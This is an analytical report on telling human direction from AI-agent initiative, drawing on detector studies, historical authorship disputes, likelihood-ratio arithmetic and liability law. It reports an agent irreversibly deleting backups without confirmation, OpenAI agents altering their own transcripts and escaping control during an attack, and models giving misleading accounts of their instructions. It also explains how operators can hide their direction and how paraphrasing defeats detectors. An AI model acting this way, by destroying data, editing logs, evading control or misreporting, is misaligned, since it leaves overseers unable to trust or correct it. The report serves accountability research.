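Most of these tests disguise only the AI texts, which understates how often detectors flag human writing. People also paraphrase their own writing or run it through editing software. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) altered human texts and kept each detector at the threshold that had flagged 1% of the originals. Binoculars flagged 14% of the paraphrased human texts, and three versions of Fast-DetectGPT flagged between 7% and 20%. Some typographical changes, which left the wording intact, raised the false positive rates of several detectors above 60%.

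If a model paraphrased a person's text, whether flagging it is a false positive depends partly on how the term is defined, because the model chose many of the words. The typographical cases are plain errors, because a person still chose every word. Rewording by a model also gives people an easy way to pass off their own thoughts as an agent's.

A flag is much weaker evidence of AI writing when human texts have also been altered. In the Triospect tests, Binoculars caught 83% of unaltered AI texts at a 1% false positive rate, a likelihood ratio of 83. It caught 30% after the texts were reworded, a ratio of 30. But if the human texts are also paraphrased, and 14% of them are flagged, the ratio falls to about 2. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different collections of text, but a flag with a ratio near 2 is far too weak to support an accusation.

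The defences can add false positives. When Bao and colleagues tested texts in which some words had been replaced with synonyms, Binoculars made 108 errors, all of them missed AI texts. Triospect, using Binoculars for its scores, missed 99 AI texts but also wrongly flagged 19 human ones. Zhao and colleagues paraphrased only texts that a model had helped to write, so their detector may have learned to treat signs of paraphrasing as signs of AI, and their tests would not reveal this.

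### Why direction is easier to hide than wording

A person who hides her direction of an agent may leave nothing to detect, whereas a humanizer has to change the text, which can leave traces that a better detector picks up.

Suppose the finance worker in the backup case wants the old backups deleted because they contain something embarrassing. She knows that switching off the idle servers would save only 7.5%, so she asks for a 20% cut and expects the agent to find the rest. An innocent user would have typed the same words and left the same transcript, so nobody can tell from it whether she wanted the backups deleted.

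The operator can also put a general permission such as "be bold, don't ask" in the standing instructions months in advance and later defend it as a way to save time. She can give the real order by phone to a colleague, who then types something vague. Or she can run the agent repeatedly until it does what she wants. In the invented reruns, the agent deleted the backups 12% of the time without "don't ask". At that rate, 20 attempts would have a 92% chance of producing at least one deletion, and the transcript of that run would contain no order to delete anything.

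A user can just as easily take credit for a model's ideas by getting a plan from a chatbot and pasting it into an agent's session as her own instruction. A search for the first mention of each idea would then lead to her, and CoTrace would credit her with the requirements. A long pasted plan might still read like a model's work, so its style could help identify the source.

A model can give a wrong account of its instructions with even less effort, because nobody has to plan it. An operator can make this more likely by telling the agent to keep its instructions confidential. If the agent then explains a deletion without mentioning the instruction "don't ask", each sentence may be true while the explanation as a whole makes the operator seem less responsible.

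Hiding direction reduces a person's control over the output. In the experiment with prompts of increasing detail, a model that received only a topic chose most of the points itself. Someone who wants a crude result, such as a deletion, can hint and wait, but someone who wants a particular contract clause or a specific false figure will usually have to state it somewhere. None of the studies of rewording and imitation measured how often people direct agents covertly, so there is no error rate for this kind of evasion.

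### Which evidence is hardest to fake?

Each kind of evidence has its own weak point, and different people are in a position to exploit it.

| Evidence | What can make it misleading | Who could do this | What limits the deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | A model rewords the text | Anyone who has the text | Imitating one particular person is hard |
| Ideas | Someone changes the content or adds details | Anyone willing to rework the text | Rewording alone changes the content little |
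| Timing | A person schedules her posts, or a script posts irregularly | The operator | Nobody can type long posts milliseconds apart |
| Transcripts and logs | Someone removes entries or gives orders elsewhere | Whoever stores the records or gives the orders | Other companies may hold their own copies |
| Reruns | The instructions, model or web pages differ from the originals | Whoever supplies the materials | The rerun should reproduce the original behaviour |

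Evidence from ideas resists rewording better than evidence from style. Across the six kinds of rewording that Bao and colleagues tested, similarity of meaning to the original varied by 6%, while similarity of grammar varied by 23%. But evidence from ideas is weaker to begin with, because a detector of ideas can be wrong about new models even when nobody is trying to fool it. Timing is probably the easiest evidence to fake, since scheduling is a normal feature of agent software.

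Transcripts contain the most information, but their reliability depends on who has kept them. An operator who stores the only copy can delete a line in seconds, though she can't easily change the cloud provider's log of commands. Agents can also alter transcripts, as OpenAI's agents did to parts of their own during the Hugging Face attack. Tamper-evident records would help reveal deleted lines, but not instructions given in an unrecorded phone call.

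Rerunning the agent can sometimes expose a doctored record. Suppose the operator removes "don't ask" from the instructions before handing them over. The investigator reruns the agent with the edited instructions and sees deletions in about 12% of runs, whereas the full instructions would have produced them in 82%. The original deletion is therefore about seven times as likely if the line was removed as if the file is complete. If one operator in twenty would remove such a line, the probability of tampering rises from 5% to about 26%, which is a good reason to look for an older copy of the file.

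## What do earlier authorship disputes teach?

Five authorship disputes from before AI agents existed are useful here because each relied on a different kind of evidence. Word counts worked very well on the *Federalist* papers, where there were two candidates and plenty of their writing to compare. They misled a scholar who credited a poem to Shakespeare, partly because he had ruled out the more likely author. They can also help identify who wrote which parts of a jointly written play, but only for large sections.

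The other two disputes, over a murder suspect's confession and the typed messages of disabled people, are closer to the problem of agents. In both, the words appeared under one person's name, and the question was how far someone else had prompted or composed them.

### Two candidates and plenty of writing

The *Federalist* papers are essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published anonymously in 1787 and 1788 to persuade New Yorkers to ratify the US Constitution. Hamilton and Madison each later claimed the same 12 essays, according to lists attributed to them. Mosteller and Wallace (1963), in *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, suggest that both men were slow to claim authorship because the essays sometimes contradicted positions the two took afterwards.

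Hamilton and Madison wrote in much the same style. In essays of known authorship, Hamilton's sentences averaged 34.55 words and Madison's 34.59. Mosteller and Wallace therefore counted individual words, and distrusted words like "war" because their frequency depends on the topic. Their best single word was "upon", which Hamilton used about three times per 1,000 words and Madison about once per 6,000. A 2,000-word essay by Hamilton should contain about six uses. If the uses fall at random, Hamilton would not use the word in such an essay 0.25% of the time and Madison 72% of the time, so its absence favours Madison by nearly 300 to 1.

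Every word supplies a likelihood ratio of this kind, and together they update whatever odds a historian started with:

final odds = initial odds × ratio for word 1 × ratio for word 2 × …

The main analysis used 30 words. Multiplying the ratios assumes that the words vary independently, and the simplest model also assumes that a writer uses a word at the same rate in every essay. Real rates vary between essays, so Mosteller and Wallace also fitted a model that allowed for this. The choice of model made a very large difference. For one essay known to be Hamilton's, the simpler model raised the odds in his favour by a factor of about 22,000.

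Words that separate two writers in one set of texts usually do worse on new texts, because some of them separated the writers only by chance. In a simpler version of their study, Mosteller and Wallace chose words using 48 texts and tested them on 48 others. The gap between the two writers' average scores shrank from 6.9 standard deviations to 4.5, though the scores still did not overlap.

The main analysis attributed all 12 disputed essays to Madison. After corrections, the odds for Madison were 80 to 1 for the weakest case, No. 55, 800 to 1 for the next weakest, and much higher for the rest. Mosteller and Wallace warn readers not to take the highest odds at face value, because the model does not account for blunders or for one man heavily revising the other's draft. The odds also depend on small details of the text. The newspaper version of No. 58 had an "upon" that a later edition dropped,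 and restoring that word cuts the odds for Madison from about 66 million to 1 to about 4 million to 1.

Few disputes offer such good conditions. Only two people were serious candidates, about 208,000 words of their undisputed writing were available, and most of it was political argument like the disputed essays. But Rudman (2012) argues that many of the 12 essays, and perhaps all of them, were joint work. He also objects that Mosteller and Wallace ignored how much each man and outside editors had changed the text, and that some of the "Madison" essays they used for comparison were not by Madison. If Rudman is right about the collaboration, the odds show whose habits dominate the printed text, but not who contributed what.

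Mosteller and Wallace got a mixed score for Federalist No. 20, one of three essays that historians already regarded as joint work by Hamilton and Madison. Madison's notes suggested that he had borrowed much of the essay from earlier writers, possibly Sir William Temple, so the score could reflect either Hamilton's words or Temple's. The same ambiguity arises when an agent takes advice from a web page and a method can attribute the result only to the human or the model.

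### When the likeliest author is not on the list

*A Funeral Elegy*, a 578-line poem in memory of William Peter, appeared in 1612 under the initials "W. S." In a 1989 book, the American literary scholar Donald Foster saw "perhaps even a strong possibility" that Shakespeare had written it. By 1996, after new tests based on rare words, he was attributing the poem to Shakespeare outright, and several North American editions of Shakespeare's collected works included it. Many readers objected that the poem didn't sound like Shakespeare. Foster's collaborator, Richard Abrams, replied that the idea of the "Shakespearean" would have to change.

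Some of Foster's tests checked whether the poem used common words at rates within Shakespeare's range, after adjusting for differences between plays and poems. The poem passed all of these tests, and none of 40 other poems from the period did nearly as well.

In *Common-words frequencies, Shakespeare's style, and the Elegy by W. S*, Craig (2002) reran several of the tests on slightly different texts. Foster's source gave 190 uses of "that" in *The Tempest*. Craig counted 206, mainly because he treated "that's" as "that is". Either rule is defensible, but on Craig's figures the poem failed on two of the five words in one of Foster's main tests, "that" and "not". A result that depends on how someone counts a contraction is too weak to identify an author.

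Foster had also discarded "by", "in", "to" and "with", arguing that other writers of the time used them about as often as Shakespeare. Craig found that "by" might be the best marker of the whole set. MacDonald Jackson had already shown that the poem failed tests on the discarded words, and he suspected unconscious bias in Foster's choice of words.

The playwright John Ford then emerged as a better candidate. According to the Washington Examiner's *The Standard Reader*, the French scholar G. D. Monsarrat became convinced while translating the poem that its ideas and stylistic tricks were Ford's. Brian Vickers reached the same conclusion, citing several hundred close parallels with Ford's work. Foster conceded in June 2002.

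Foster had noticed the resemblance years earlier but thought Ford was imitating W. S. By Foster's account, he could not believe Ford would deceive the Peter family, whom Ford knew well, and he saw no financial motive for linking Shakespeare to a privately printed poem. He had let a guess about what Ford would do outweigh the evidence of style. Shambaugh's odds in the MJ Rathbun case depend on similar guesses about the operator.

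Foster had a good record elsewhere, including correctly naming the author of *Primary Colors*, an anonymous novel about Bill Clinton's first presidential campaign. But a text can pass many tests for one writer because it resembles that writer's work, and still be by someone whose work it resembles more. In the same way, an agent's plan can look like the model's work when it could have come from a web page or a colleague that nobody thought to compare.

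### Dividing a play between two writers

Most scholars now accept that Shakespeare wrote at least part of *Titus Andronicus*, a tragedy from around 1590, but they disagree about whether the playwright George Peele also wrote part of it. The title pages don't settle the question, because the three earliest editions named no author and the collected plays of 1623 named only Shakespeare.

Much of the argument concerns feminine endings, where a line of verse finishes on an extra unstressed syllable. In 1931 Philip Timberlake found them in 2.7% of the lines in Act 1 and 2.4% in each of scenes 2.1 and 4.1. Some other scenes in the play had far more, including one with 20.2%. Shakespeare's averages ran from 4.3% to 16.8% and Peele's from 1.5% to 5.4%. The low-scoring parts therefore look unlike Shakespeare, but they fit Christopher Marlowe (0.4% to 3.7%) and Thomas Kyd (1.2% to 10.2%) as well as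 they fit Peele.

A single scene is also a small sample. In a scene of 125 lines, 2.4% is three lines. A writer whose usual rate was 4.3%, the bottom of Shakespeare's range, would produce three or fewer about one time in five.

The division is convincing mainly because other measures agree with it. Jackson found in 1979 that rare words were unusually scarce in the same three parts of the play, as they are in Peele's plays. In 1987 Marina Tarlinskaja found an older pattern of stressed syllables in those parts, also close to Peele's. This agreement is not conclusive. Jackson acknowledged that the vocabulary could differ because Shakespeare returned to revise a play from his youth, and some editors continued to argue that he wrote the whole play.

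All these tests assign whole acts or scenes to an author. Finer evidence is more ambiguous. The word "palliament", meaning a robe, occurs only in *Titus* and in a poem by Peele, so either Peele reused his own word or Shakespeare borrowed it. An agent's run can depend on a four-word instruction, which is much closer in scale to a single word than to a whole act.

The scholars also disagreed about which evidence should count. Hereward Price argued in 1943 that a play's construction is a better guide to its authorship than its phrases, which anyone can borrow. He thought the opening scene sounded like Peele but that Shakespeare had planned it. John Dover Wilson believed that Peele had written most of the original text, and that Shakespeare had revised it so thoroughly that the artistic responsibility was Shakespeare's. The questions of who worded the scene, who planned it and who was responsible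 for it thus had different answers, as they can for one step of an agent's run.

### A confession with the questions removed

On 2 November 1952, two teenagers, Derek Bentley and Chris Craig, climbed onto the roof of a London warehouse they meant to burgle. A police officer caught Bentley there. While Bentley was under arrest, Craig shot another officer dead. The jury convicted both of murder. Craig was 16, too young for the death penalty, but Bentley was 19 and was hanged in January 1953.

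Part of the case against Bentley was a sentence in his statement to the police: "I did not know he was going to use the gun." It comes before any mention of shooting. The judge told the jury that the words "the gun", at that point in the story, implied that Bentley already knew Craig had one.

Three officers swore that Bentley had dictated the statement unaided. Bentley said the police had asked him questions and written up his answers as a continuous account. A prison doctor found that he could not even recognise all the letters of the alphabet (Lancaster University, *Case notes*, 2018), so he had little chance of checking what they had written.

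The linguist Malcolm Coulthard describes his test of the two accounts in *… and then …*. He noticed how often the statement used "then" to mean "next", and compared this with the frequency in other statements and in COBUILD, a large collection of spoken English.

| Text | Words | "Then" per 1,000 words | Uses of "I then" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bentley's statement | 588 | 18.7 | 3 |
| Three police officers' statements | 2,270 | 12.8 | 9 in one statement of 980 words |
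| Three ordinary witness statements | 930 | 1.1 | 0 |
| COBUILD spoken English | about 1.5 million | 2.1 | 9 |

The position of "then" in Bentley's statement was even more unusual than its frequency. Ordinary speakers in the COBUILD corpus said "then I" ten times as often as "I then", but the statement has phrases such as "I then ran out after them". When Bentley testified in court, he put "then" in the usual place both times he used it.

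These counts suggest that a police officer chose some of the words. They don't show that anyone asked questions, because an officer could have taken down an unprompted story and put it into police language out of habit. As evidence of questioning, Coulthard used sentences about things that did not happen, which people telling a story usually mention only when the listener might have expected them. One of his examples, "Up to then Chris had not said anything", is weak because Craig speaks three sentences later, which could explain the remark. A better example is "There was nobody else there at the time", which comes just after the account of Craig firing. Coulthard could find no reason for this remark in the story, and concludes that an officer probably asked whether anyone else was there and wrote down the answer as a sentence.

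The sentence about the gun fits the same pattern. If an officer asked whether Bentley knew that Craig was going to use the gun, and Bentley said no, then the officer chose both the phrase "the gun" and its place in the story, and the judge's inference about what Bentley knew would fail. Police officers did turn questions and answers into statements this way. In another murder case a year later, a senior officer told the court that if he asked a suspect whether he had worn his shoes that Sunday and the suspect said yes, he would write down "On that Sunday I wore my shoes".

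The comparison has weaknesses. Lancaster University points out that the samples were tiny, that the three officers may not have written like whoever took Bentley's statement, and that police may have altered the witness statements too. COBUILD is large enough, but much everyday speech does not narrate events in order, and such speech would contain fewer uses of "then". The contrast in the table is still too big for these objections to explain easily, and the evidence from the oddly placed negatives does not depend on that contrast.

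At the 1998 appeal, the defence used the linguistic analysis to challenge the statement's reliability and, through it, the officers' credibility. The Lord Chief Justice and two colleagues criticised the original judge's summing-up and allowed the appeal, 45 years after Bentley's death. The outcome is consistent with Coulthard's analysis, but it does not prove that the evidence about the word "then" decided the case.

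An operator who hands over an agent's messages but leaves out her own creates a document like Bentley's statement. It reads as the agent's unprompted account, although each passage may be a reply to something she typed. An investigator using Coulthard's method could look for remarks that nothing else in the text explains. If the closing report in the backup case said "I did not contact the legal department" and lawyers were mentioned nowhere else, the investigator would have reason to ask whether someone had raised the subject in a missing message. But models often add unnecessary caveats, so the investigator would first need to know how often this one makes such remarks unprompted.

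### Showing two people different pictures

In facilitated communication, a helper supports the hand or arm of a disabled person who is typing. The messages were sometimes far more sophisticated than anything the person had been able to express before. Word counts would have helped little in showing who composed them, because nobody had a sample of the person's unaided writing. Researchers instead controlled what the helper and the typist each knew.

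In a 1993 experiment by Wheeler, Jacobson, Paglieri and Schwartz, participants had to name or describe pictures. They typed without help, with a facilitator who did not know what the picture showed, or with a facilitator who had also seen a picture. In the last condition, the facilitator's picture sometimes differed from the participant's. The table uses invented pictures to show why the difference matters.

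| Participant sees | Facilitator sees | Typed answer | Who supplied the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | Cup | "Cup" | Could be either |
| Cup | Hat | "Cup" | The participant |
| Cup | Hat | "Hat" | The facilitator |

Whenever the participant and facilitator saw different pictures, the only correct labels were for the facilitator's picture. The participants could not do the task without the facilitators' help. Nine other blind studies from 1993 to 1998, using methods such as screens, earphones and blindfolds, also found that users failed when the facilitator lacked the information.

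The facilitators did not know that they were choosing the answers, so their sincerity was no evidence that the messages came from the participants. An operator can likewise be sincere but wrong about how much of an agent's work she directed.

The top row of the table resembles the case of the deleted backups, where the same report could follow whether or not the user gave an order. The test became informative once the researchers made the two explanations predict different answers. ICML did something similar with its peer reviewers by hiding prompts where a model would read them and a person would probably overlook them.

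An investigator could adapt the method to an account whose owner says the agent writes its own posts. She could put one distinctive fact in the pages the agent reads and mention another only in an email to the owner. If the second fact appears in the posts and the agent has no access to the email, the owner is supplying at least some of the content.

This would show how the account works now, but it would be weaker evidence about an old post. The researchers could safely apply their findings to earlier messages of the same kind because their participants could not name the pictures without help. But an operator and a model can each think of deleting old backups, so showing that the operator supplied today's idea doesn't establish who supplied last month's.

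### What courts ask of linguistic evidence

In US federal courts, a judge decides whether expert evidence is reliable enough for a jury to hear. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (Mikros, 2025) lists the factors judges consider under the 1993 *Daubert* decision, which *Kumho Tire* extended in 1999: whether the method can be tested, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, how often it is wrong, whether standards govern its use, and how widely experts in the field accept it. Mikros concludes that linguists must validate their methods on real data and report the error rates.

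Some of the older cases would fare much better than others under these factors. Mosteller and Wallace tried their method on dozens of texts whose authors they knew, so a judge could see how well it performed. Anyone can repeat Coulthard's count of "then", but three witness statements cannot show how often an honestly dictated statement would look like Bentley's. Foster's common-word tests gave a different answer when someone else did the counting.

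Foster says that courts have long demanded more of such evidence than literary journals do. He thinks a court would not let an expert testify that Shakespeare "was simply not a man to write that sort of thing", though his own reason for excluding Ford was similar.

Opposing experts often object that anyone can use any word. A defence linguist argued this in the case of the Unabomber, who posted bombs to people in the United States between 1978 and 1995 and wrote a 35,000-word manifesto. FBI analysts had found similarities between the manifesto and papers belonging to the suspect, Ted Kaczynski. The linguist picked out 12 of the shared terms, including "clearly", "moreover" and "propaganda", as likely to occur in any text that argues a case.

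The analysts responded by searching the web. About 3 million documents contained at least one of the 12 items, but only 69 contained them all, and all 69 were versions of the manifesto. Coulthard considers this a powerful demonstration that a combination of ordinary words can be distinctive. The result is weaker than it looks, because a 35,000-word document has far more room for 12 common expressions than a typical web page. Comparing the manifesto with other political writing of that length would have been fairer.

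The same objection applies to evidence about agents. If an expert says that an agent's output repeats a phrase from its operator's instructions, a court should ask how often the phrase appears without that instruction.

### When one of the writers can be rerun

With a model, an expert can often find that out. No one can collect new essays from Hamilton, and Coulthard had only three witness statements to work with, but an investigator with access to the original model can generate as many reports as she can pay for. She can also decide which features to count before testing them on fresh runs, so that she doesn't pick the convenient ones, as Foster may have done. The extra reports show the model's habits, but they don't add to the sample of the operator's writing, which may consist of a few short messages.

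Some inferences about people fail when applied to models. In 1979 an English court convicted four men of killing a newspaper delivery boy, Carl Bridgewater, solely on a confession by one of them, Patrick Molloy. The police supported the confession with a record of an earlier interview in which he appeared to have said much the same things in the same words. The prosecution treated the match as a sign that both documents were reliable.

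Coulthard drew the opposite conclusion, because people rarely tell a story twice in the same words. In one set of experiments, people who had just taken part in a five-minute conversation could recall at most 5% of its wording. The match therefore suggested that someone had made up the interview from the confession, or copied both from a third text. Coulthard never put this argument to the court, because new evidence from document and handwriting analysts led the Crown to concede the appeal first.

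The same match between two documents from an agent would be much weaker evidence of forgery. If the first document is still in the agent's context, the agent can reproduce whole paragraphs of it exactly. Two separate runs might also describe a simple task in nearly identical sentences. An investigator who applied Coulthard's reasoning to an agent's documents could mistake normal behaviour for forgery.

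Rerunning a model also removes the effects of hindsight, provided that the investigator restores the original files and messages. The model then receives the request for a 20% cut with no information about what happened next. But if someone asks the finance worker what she meant by the request, she will answer knowing that the backups are gone and that she may get the blame.

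## Is the evidence good enough to hold someone accountable?

An employer considering whether to dismiss the engineer in the backup case needs much stronger evidence than a researcher choosing which transcripts to read. If few runs involve the behavior a method is meant to detect, most of the runs it flags can be false positives even when it classifies most runs correctly. A flag from such a method can justify an inquiry, but it isn't enough by itself to justify punishing anyone.

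Whether a person or the model had the idea also matters less than one might expect in many legal disputes. A company can be liable for how it set up, tested or supervised an agent even if nobody told the agent to do harm.

### Why about half the accusations are wrong

Suppose a company has 1,000 transcripts in which an agent deleted data, and an operator directed the deletion in 5% of them. A method catches 90% of the directed transcripts and wrongly flags 5% of the others. The table shows the average result.

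| | Directed by the operator | Not directed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 47.5 | 92.5 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 902.5 | 907.5 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Of the 92.5 accusations, 47.5 (51%) are wrong. That share is ten times the false positive rate because undirected runs outnumber directed ones 19 to 1.

The likelihood ratio gives the same answer. A flag is 18 times as likely on a directed run as on an undirected one (90% ÷ 5%), so it raises the odds of direction from 1:19 to 18:19, a probability of 49%. With the same ratio, a flag would mean a 15% chance of direction if operators directed only 1% of the deletions, and a 95% chance if they directed half.

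An investigator rarely knows which past cases to use for her initial estimate of whether a human directed a deletion. She could count all deletions by the company's agents, or only those where the operator had written "don't ask", and the share that humans directed might differ greatly between the two groups.

The accuracy assumed for the invented method is also optimistic. IdeaLens was about that accurate at distinguishing documents based on a complete human outline from those based on only a topic, but those documents were generated from single prompts. None of the experiments described earlier measured how often a method wrongly classifies a long agent run as directed by its operator.

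### Why a second opinion may add little

If one flag leaves the odds about even, a second flag might seem to settle the matter. How much it adds depends on whether the two methods make the same mistakes:

final odds = initial odds × ratio for flag 1 × ratio for flag 2, given flag 1

If the second method were just as accurate and its errors were unrelated to the first's, both methods would flag 40.5 of the directed runs and only 2.4 of the undirected ones. A run flagged by both would then have a 94% chance of being directed.

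Now suppose both methods analyze the same transcript for similar features. Of the runs that the first flagged, the second also flags 95% of the directed ones and 80% of the undirected ones. The second flag then has a likelihood ratio of only 95 ÷ 80, or about 1.2, and raises the probability of direction from 49% to 53%.

Much of the evidence about agents overlaps because it comes from the same record. CoTrace's scores, another model's rating of who led the work, and the agent's own explanation after the run are all based on one transcript. If somebody deleted a line from it, all three would probably be wrong. The cloud provider's login records would add more than another reading of the transcript, even if they were less informative by themselves, because a different company kept them.

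### How much certainty each decision needs

| Decision | Cost of a mistake | Is one flag with a ratio of 18 enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing transcripts for review | Some of a reviewer's time | Yes |
| Judging whether a model misbehaved unprompted | A needless fix, or a fault left in place | Not for one run |
| Giving credit | Undeserved or missing recognition | Only as a reason to ask about the work |
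| Disciplining a person | Possibly her job | No |
| Deciding a lawsuit | Damages, and harm to a reputation | No |

The method works well for choosing which transcripts to read. A reviewer would read 93 instead of 1,000 and still find 45 of the 50 directed runs.

Safety testers often want to know how common something is, not what happened in one run. A method with known error rates can answer that even if many of its individual flags are wrong:

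true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) ÷ (share caught − false positive rate)

With 9.25% of runs flagged, the estimated share directed by the operator is (9.25% − 5%) ÷ (90% − 5%), which is exactly 5%. If a single run is not flagged, there is a 99.4% chance that the operator did not direct it, but that chance was already 95% before anyone applied the method. Even if the operator did not direct a run, the model may not have acted unprompted, since the instruction could have come from the user or a web page.

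When the decision is about credit, the organisation can usually ask the person to explain and defend the work, as Ye's peer reviewer could. That answer may matter more than who first thought of the idea.

An employer who wants to be 95% sure before disciplining someone, starting from odds of 1:19, needs evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 361, which is 20 times that of the flag. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes a bill, SB 947, that would stop employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. Employers who relied primarily on one would need a human to "corroborate" its output. By mid-September 2026, the legislature had passed the bill, but the governor had not yet signed it. A manager might satisfy such a rule just by reading the transcript the system had analyzed, without making the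 finding much more reliable.

In most US civil lawsuits, the plaintiff has to show that her claim is more likely true than not. The flag falls just short of that standard, at 49%. But a court may not need to decide who directed the agent.

### Laws that rule out blaming the agent

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from arguing in defence "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff" (*Civil Code section 1714.46*). The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". The state Assembly approved the final version of the bill by 78 votes to none (LegiScan, *CA AB316*, 2025).

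Suppose a customer whose records were in the deleted backups sues the company. The company can't defend itself by proving that the agent decided on its own to delete them. It can still argue that the deletion did not cause the customer's loss, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else, such as the developer, shares the fault. The customer still has to prove her case, because the section removes a defence without creating a new kind of claim.

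Attribution methods are therefore still useful, but for different purposes. If reruns show that the agent deletes backups in 82% of runs with "don't ask" in its instructions, the company will struggle to argue that the deletion was unforeseeable. This evidence would help the customer, even though it also suggests that no one ordered the deletion. The section doesn't settle how the company, its engineer, the finance worker and the developer should divide the blame.

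California's suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack also depends little on showing who had the idea. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November 2026, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, without proper oversight, and ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. If these allegations are true, OpenAI is at fault whether or not anyone there wanted the attack.

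The state also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards. It says the company admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The state is suing under California's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. It wants court-ordered changes, any profits from the alleged violations, and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation of the competition law by each defendant.

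No court has yet ruled on these allegations. An OpenAI spokesperson said the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also said the company had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

Attribution would probably matter more in a criminal case, because serious crimes usually require proof of what a person knew or intended. According to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, several US senators from both parties want the makers and users of advanced models to face criminal as well as civil liability.

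### Who benefits from calling an agent autonomous?

*Agents without Agency*, by Timaite and Castelle, argues that agency is something people attribute to one another, not a property a model can have more or less of. Attributing agency normally includes holding the other party answerable. A company that persuades the public its products act by themselves can shift blame onto a neural network that can't answer for anything. Timaite and Castelle warn that legal personhood for AI agents would allow "agency washing", in which corporations avoid liability for what their products do, though they think such personhood is unlikely soon.

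The complaint against OpenAI makes a similar point when it objects to "science fiction fantasies of 'rogue' AI systems". But a company's motive for calling an agent autonomous is not evidence that somebody directed it. METR found that the OpenAI agents recognised the attack as outside their assigned tasks. Even if the agents acted on their own initiative, OpenAI could still be responsible for letting them do it.

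Other people benefit when the harm is attributed to human direction. A developer facing a claim over a dangerous model would rather show that an operator ordered the harm, and the operator could blame the user.

Sometimes a person calls the agent autonomous while keeping the benefit of what it did. Koebler (2026), in *A Man and His Muse AI Agent Sue Meta*, interviewed Joe Thomas, whose countertop business lost access to its Facebook pages after he let his AI agent run them. Thomas said of the agent, "She filed the whole lawsuit herself." He has since regained the pages but is still seeking $75,000. Even if the agent did start the lawsuit alone, Thomas has adopted it by continuing it, and it would be odd to excuse him from answering for the claims in it.

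### Finding where the agent left its task

*Acting with AI*, the June 2026 liability framework, replaces the question of whose idea it was with the question of where the run departed from what the person had authorised, which is more often possible to answer from a log. It applies four tests to the harmful step. The table shows how they apply to the deletion.

| Test | The deleted backups |
|---|---|
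| Did a person set an overall objective? | Yes, a 20% cut in cloud costs |
| Do stated sub-goals or tool calls connect it to the harmful step? | Yes, the billing query and the plan |
| Was the step within the agent's stated capabilities and permissions? | Probably, since its account could delete files |
| Did it cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation? | Yes, nobody can restore the files |

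The deletion would count as a harmful method of pursuing an authorised goal. Under the framework, this is like hiring an independent contractor, where someone who specifies only the result is generally not liable for the methods the contractor picks. The finance worker would therefore probably not be liable. Liability would fall on whoever let the agent make irreversible changes without a check, which could be the developer or the company that deployed it. The engineer's "don't ask" could increase her share of the liability if she knowingly gave up a meaningful chance to review such actions.

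Under the framework, the developer would instead be strictly liable for a defective design if the agent had dropped the task and pursued a new aim that nobody had accepted. The analogy is to an employee on a "frolic", the legal term for going off on business of one's own, for which the employer is not liable.

This approach avoids having to decide whether the idea of deleting backups came from the web page or the model. The comparison with contractors is less convincing. When a customer isn't liable for a contractor's methods, the contractor usually is, but an agent has no money and can't be sued. Assigning the agent's share of the liability to the developer may be good policy, but it doesn't follow from the comparison. The framework also hasn't been tested against court decisions, and it could clear a user who deliberately hinted at the deletion instead of ordering it.

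The companies most likely to face a claim often control the logs. *Acting with AI* proposes that courts treat missing or selective logs as evidence of defective design and count that evidence against whoever controlled the recording. This would give companies a reason to keep good records, but a court would still have to distinguish a deliberate gap from a technical failure.

### Paying for harm without finding fault

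Some legal scholars, including David Vladeck, favour strict liability, under which a company pays for certain harms even if it was not careless. The customer in the backup case could then recover her loss without showing who or what initiated the deletion. *Acting with AI* accepts that this would serve victims better where evidence about the interaction is genuinely unavailable. Compulsory insurance or a compensation fund could do the same.

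Under strict liability, it may still matter whether the user directed the action. If the user ordered the deletion and the agent carried it out correctly, it is hard to call the product defective. A rule that made developers pay anyway would also make them cover the losses from their customers' bad decisions. Strict liability is therefore most attractive for deciding who compensates an outsider, and much less useful to an employer who needs to know whether an employee did something wrong.

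### How people divide the blame

Judges and jurors also bring their own intuitions about cause and blame. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested such intuitions in five online experiments with people in the UK and the US. Participants read about an AI that hacked bank accounts after dealing with a user. They then rated each party separately from 0 to 100, so blaming one more did not require blaming the other less.

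One experiment varied who had chosen what.

| Version of the story | AI as cause | User as cause | Blame for AI | Blame for user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User asked for money by hacking | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| User asked for money, AI chose hacking | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| AI chose both the goal and hacking | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |

The middle version is closest to the backup case. Participants blamed the AI more than the user, but they still gave the user a score of 50 for an innocent request. Whether the AI had also picked the goal made almost no difference. The user's blame changed by 37 points depending on whether she had specified the method, so a single disputed sentence in a transcript could matter a great deal.

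People judged humans and AIs differently in the same position. When the researchers swapped the roles, so that an AI asked for money and a person decided to hack the banks, blame for the person rose above 90 and blame for the AI fell to about 25.

How the story described the AI also affected the user's score. In another experiment, the story split the AI into a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. In the version where the user had asked only for money, this cut her blame from 50 to 28, although she had done nothing different. Adding a developer who had skipped safety tests also lowered the user's ratings but barely changed the AI's. Lawyers could exploit this, because a diagram that shows an agent as several components might make its operator look less responsible than a diagram with one box.

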